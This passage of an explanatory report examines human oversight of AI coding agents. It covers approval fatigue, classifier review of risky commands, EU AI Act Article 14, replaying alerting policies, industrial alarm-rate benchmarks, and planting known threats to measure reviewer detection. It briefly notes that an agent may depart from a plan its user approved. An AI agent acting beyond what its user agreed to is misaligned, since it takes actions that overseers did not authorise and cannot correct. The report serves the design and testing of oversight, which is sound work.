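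The proposed remedies change both the approval request and the reviewer's job. At important moments, the program could ask people to write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state which assumption their approval depends on. It could also present a finished unit of work as one batch, so that the reviewer can judge related changes together. Employers could require breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving. To check whether review still works, they could watch for approvals that get faster while the work gets more complex, or plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

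Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as they happen, and that agents may be changing too fast for people to adapt. They answer the objection that better explanations would be enough by arguing that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. They also admit that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

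The argument is strongest on how people change over months, which a one-session study cannot measure, but it is weaker as a plan for approval requests. Breaks and shorter shifts might bring reviewers back to their early level, which was 17% for Anthropic's testers. Asking people to justify each decision could raise that level, but would be unbearable hundreds of times a day. The remedies can work only if something else handles most of the requests, and Mitchell and colleagues do include automatic checks and limits on what needs approval. Few of the remedies are supported by evidence from work with AI agents.

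### Keeping people for plans and high-stakes changes

The alternative is to let a classifier review ordinary actions and ask people only about plans and the few changes that could do serious harm. The comparison with the testers supports this approach, as does the fact that people do engage with plans. It also takes much less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. If a developer's agents take 1,000 actions a day, that is eight requests. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 16 minutes, compared with more than 33 hours for all 1,000. A model made the estimate, and some actions that are reversible in principle are very hard to reverse, so the real list would be longer, but it could be several times longer and still be manageable.

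Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which assumes that they will review them much better than the testers did. They may, because the requests would be rare and the person would know why they were getting one, but nobody has tested this with real developers. The request should state the consequence, such as "this will delete 40,000 customer records", and not just the command.

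A designer also has to decide whether people may overrule the classifier. The testers approved 85% of the commands that it blocked, so people who could release any blocked command with one click might release most of them. In Claude Code, the classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. That extra step adds the kind of friction that Mitchell and colleagues want, and it comes up rarely.

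Automated review doesn't address Mitchell and colleagues' concern about skill, which developers also need to judge a plan. An agent may also depart from an approved plan, so something still has to compare its actions with what the user agreed to. On present evidence, classifiers are better than people at reviewing obviously dangerous commands, but people are needed to answer questions about what they meant. The remedies of Mitchell and colleagues are most useful for the decisions left to people.

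### How experienced users supervise

Users were already moving toward less manual approval before auto mode became the default. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

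Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data. An increase from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms, but experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which would leave more time to interrupt in each turn. Interruptions per hour of the agent's work would be a better measure.

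People's reasons for interrupting agents are little evidence that they are catching dangerous actions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions are useful for supervising the quality of the work, but it is doubtful that they would also stop a dangerous command, which can finish in under a second.

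The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic's data can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. The comparison between new and experienced users is also open to selection bias, because people who trusted the agent from the beginning are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

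### What European law asks for

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

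Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, how independently the system works and how people use it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two overlook different errors. If each caught 17% of the errors independently, together they would catch 31%, but if they overlooked the same ones, they would still catch 17%.

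The law sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. But a company that relied on approval requests alone would have trouble calling its oversight effective if its reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers.

A coding agent for ordinary software work is probably not a high-risk system, though an agent that screens job applicants could be one. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The new schedule covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus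 on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

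## Testing an alerting policy

A company that has to show its oversight is effective can check some of the guesses behind its alerting policy against records of past events before launch, but it can check the rest only with people who use the policy in real work.

### Replaying past events

In a replay, a program runs the proposed rule over a log of past events and records which ones would have raised an alert, and when. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani did this on a small scale when they calculated how many email alerts a four-minute limit would have moved out of people's busy spells.

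The log has to include events that raised no alert, because the old policy's misses are among them. Somebody then marks, with hindsight, the events that needed a person. The rule must use only information that was available when each event happened. If an email's record includes a flag that the user added later, a rule that uses the flag will seem better than it is. The designer should also set the threshold on the earlier weeks of the log and do the counting on the later ones.

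Suppose three coding agents sent a developer 8,000 messages in 160 working hours, and 40 of these concerned a problem that only the developer could settle. The old policy sends its alerts immediately. The proposed policy has a higher threshold for alerting and holds each alert until the developer reaches a breakpoint, which adds an average delay of 1.5 minutes. A problem that raises no alert waits an average of 30 minutes until the developer looks.

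| | Old policy | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,920 | 480 |
| Alerts per hour | 12 | 3 |
| Problems missed | 2 | 4 |
| Average delay per problem | 1.5 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

The proposed rule adds nearly two hours of waiting over the whole log and removes 1,440 alerts. If an agent's time is worth as much as the developer's, the rule is better as long as each interruption loses the developer more than about five seconds of work. The count of misses is much less certain than the count of alerts, because missing 4 problems out of 40 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 4% to 23%.

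A replay cannot show how people will adapt to a new policy, because the log records people working under the old one. If the developer comes to rely on the alerts and a missed problem then waits an hour, the average delay rises from 4.4 minutes to 7.4. The developer might also answer faster because more of the alerts are real. The agents would behave differently too, since an agent that gets its answer later does something else in the meantime, and the rest of the log no longer applies. A replay is therefore useful for rejecting a bad rule, but a trial is needed to show that a rule works.

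### Benchmarks for alarm rates

Designers can compare their alert rate with published targets for industrial plants. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) lists its categories. In normal operation, an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one to two is manageable, and more than ten is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, operators should be able to manage fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. If there are more than 100, they will probably stop using the alarm system.

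These numbers rest on less evidence than their long use suggests. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces the guide largely to a 1997 report for the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator's survey found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes, so the target of one was an ambition rather than normal practice. According to *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs*, a trade-press item, the American standard ISA-18.2 turned the target into about 150 alarms a day in 2009, the international standard IEC 62682 gave about 144 in 2014, and a new edition of ISA-18.2 dropped the daily figure in 2016.

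A daily average doesn't show bursts. If 144 alarms arrive in six ten-minute bursts of 24, the average is one per ten minutes, but the operator is overwhelmed six times a day. A plant with an ordinary average can also have a serious problem. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a safety briefing, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which arrived at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, or two to three per ten minutes, about half the average in the British survey. In one incident, the plant produced 8,500 alarms at about 12 a minute.

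The target for upsets has better support. Reising and Montgomery cite an analysis of operators in simulator training, who needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, they have 480 seconds in every ten minutes, enough for just under ten alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments that tested the target directly. Students working on a simulated pipeline responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, and more slowly at 20. Professional operators and controllers then worked for an hour at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate. At the highest, they took almost 26 seconds, which adds up to almost 13 minutes of work every ten minutes, and a queue began to form.

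The professionals had nothing to do except handle alarms, so these experiments show an upper limit on what operators can handle. They also don't support a threshold of one alarm per ten minutes, since the students did as well at one per minute. The lower target may still be sensible for operators who have other work, but nobody derived it by measuring that work.

Few plants meet both targets. Reising and Montgomery studied 37 operator consoles. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, but 24 of them had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. The industry as a whole probably does worse, because companies had better records for their better consoles.

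A designer of AI agents can use the same calculation without adopting its numbers. If an approval request takes two minutes to check properly, a reviewer with 480 seconds available in every ten minutes can handle four requests, provided they do nothing else.

### Measuring people's responses

The first number to collect after launch is the predictive value of the alerts, which is the share that were about a real problem. Someone has to judge which ones were, and the people who receive the alerts may disagree. Atkinson had operators at a British plant run through the same simulated faults and rate each alarm on the five-point usefulness questionnaire in EEMUA 191. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance, agreement was 0.175 among 13 operators in one exercise and 0.196 among six in another. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The weights that turn these ratings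 into a usefulness score were originally "fairly arbitrary", according to the 1997 report, and later editions of the guide dropped such warnings. A designer should therefore judge alerts by what turned out to be wrong with the machine and use ratings only as evidence of annoyance.

The response rate is the share of alerts that people act on, and the response time is how long they take to do so. Both are ambiguous. For example, a falling response rate could mean that people have stopped paying attention or that the alerts have become less useful.

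A more specific sign is the share of alerts that people answer faster than they could have read them. At a normal reading speed, a 60-word request takes about 15 seconds, so someone who approves it after three seconds has not read it all. But people may recognize a familiar command at a glance. To set a fair minimum time, the designer can time people who have to explain each request after they answer it, including requests they have seen many times.

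All these measures should be broken down by how many alerts the person has already seen that day. Each person has to be compared with themselves, because the fastest clickers get through the most requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further measures, such as whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They also warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people have a reason to influence it. Reviewers who learn that quick approvals count against them can wait before clicking.

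### Planting known threats

None of these measures gives the share of real problems that people catch, because nobody has a list of the problems that everyone missed. In a seeded test, the testers plant the problems themselves, so they know how many there were to catch. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives into scans of passengers' bags. A screener who reports a fake threat learns immediately that it was a test, and airports use the results to find screeners who need more training. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), regulators in many countries require the system, but its images sometimes look unrealistic. A screener who learns to spot the flaws in the fake images will score well without getting better at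 finding real threats.

Fake threats may also help screeners find real ones, because people often miss things that they seldom see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect and changed its explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible. In most of the research, people can still tell targets from other objects, but they demand more evidence before they report one. In simple laboratory tasks, part of the effect may come from habit, because people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to press the key too soon. When one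 experiment let people correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the rarity of targets made people more reluctant to report them, but only if they were told after each case whether they had been right. Constant feedback probably teaches people how rare the targets are. Supervisors seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects them. Supervisors can still learn from experience that nearly everything is harmless, as breast screening suggests. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report that readers missed 30% of cancers in their clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

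A study of alarms found contrary evidence. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, had people look for target alarms in a list and found no difference in detection when the targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of it. Only the speed at which the alarms appeared mattered. But even 2% is 20 times the rate of one dangerous command in a thousand.

### What planted cases do to detection

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared on 25 of 250 ordinary screens. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 screens with a T and told the students the answer after each of those 50. The students found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the planted screens, and they raised hardly any false alarms. This agrees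 with earlier work by Wolfe's group, which tried seven remedies and found that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts also increased false alarms, so a designer should check for both missed targets and false alarms.

When students searched for both Ts and Os, planted Ts mostly helped them find Ts. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew people's gaze toward similar shapes but did not make them search more of the screen. Similarly, if every planted command in a test of coding agents deletes files, reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords. Very rare kinds of threat need particular care. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found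 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Planting cases isn't always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Because planted cases can improve detection, a seeded test probably overestimates how often reviewers catch real problems in ordinary work. Suppose one approval request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the designer plants another ten in every 1,000. The reviewer now meets 11 dangerous requests instead of one, and will probably catch a larger share of them. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the planted letters raised the share of screens with a T from 10% to 25%. A designer can estimate the size of the bias by planting cases at different rates for two groups of reviewers. If the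 group with fewer planted cases catches a smaller share of them, detection without any is probably lower still.

Planting fewer cases reduces this distortion but makes the test slower. If one request in 100 is planted, a test with 100 planted cases needs 10,000 requests. That would take more than three months for a developer who gets 100 requests a day, or about a week for a team of 20 such developers. Reviewing the 100 planted cases at two minutes each also takes more than three hours, and a reviewer who has just caught a fake may check the next real request less carefully. Planted actions must also be harmless if approved, as in Anthropic's study.

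### How many planted cases to use

If people catch 80 of 100 planted cases, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, but another 100 cases would probably give a different number. The usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of cases. Here it gives 7.8 percentage points on either side. A slightly more accurate method, Wilson's, gives a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. With 25 cases and 20 caught, the interval runs from 61% to 91%, which is too wide to be much use. With 400 cases and 320 caught, it runs from 76% to 84%. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

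Comparing two policies takes even more planted cases. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 under one policy and 70 of 100 under another, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a designer needs about 290 cases for each policy. This calculation assumes the cases are independent. A hundred cases split among five reviewers provide less information than a hundred independent cases, because one careless reviewer can miss many of them.

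Few teams can run such tests for every change. A sensible routine is to plant a few cases continuously, pool the results over months, and reserve larger tests for changes that affect what people see. A small sample can still be enough to detect a severe problem, such as a reviewer missing nine of the first ten planted cases, without calculating a confidence interval.

### Checking that fewer alarms means better results

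Reducing the number of alarms is often easy, because a few sources produce many of them, but showing that operators then do better is harder. Snelgar (2015), in *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, used six months of data from a large industrial site to identify changes that could cut its alarms by about 40%. This projection from a log has the same limits as a replay. Stanton et al. reviewed the published evidence and concluded that alarm reduction had been less successful than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. An alarm that needs no action may still show an operator how a fault is developing.

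Reising and Montgomery also looked for practices associated with low alarm rates at consoles. No single practice was strongly related to the alarm rate, and a model combining several accounted for only about half of the variation. They recommend continuous measurement and improvement over any single remedy.

A test of an alarm reduction should measure outcomes as well as alarms, before and after the change. The outcomes should include detection of planted cases, time to respond to real problems, and preventable harm. The test also needs a comparison group, because alarm counts can fall for other reasons, such as the departure of a patient who set off many alarms. Introducing the change in one unit at a time, in random order, lets the units that are still waiting serve as the comparison.

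### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| People answer many requests faster than they could read them | Too many requests, or requests that all look alike |
| Response time doesn't increase when the proposed action is more complicated | The request does not show the consequences |
| Approvals get faster during the day but the approval rate stays the same | Approval fatigue |
| The average alert rate is low, but alerts arrive in bursts | One fault sets off several alerts that should be one |
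| A few sources produce most of the alerts | A wrong limit or a faulty detector, which a new threshold for everything will not fix |
| People mute the alerts or send them to a folder | Too many false alarms, or an underestimate of the cost of interruption |
| Problems come to light by chance, with no alert beforehand | The threshold is too high, or the detector does not cover that kind of problem |
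| People check the machines as often as they did before the alerts existed | They do not trust silence, perhaps because of earlier misses |
| People have stopped checking, and nobody notices when the alerting system fails | Too much reliance, and no regular signal that the system is working |
| Delays are much longer than the replay predicted | People look less often than they did when the log was made |
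| People catch nearly all planted cases, but real problems still get through | The planted cases are too easy, too frequent or unlike the real ones |
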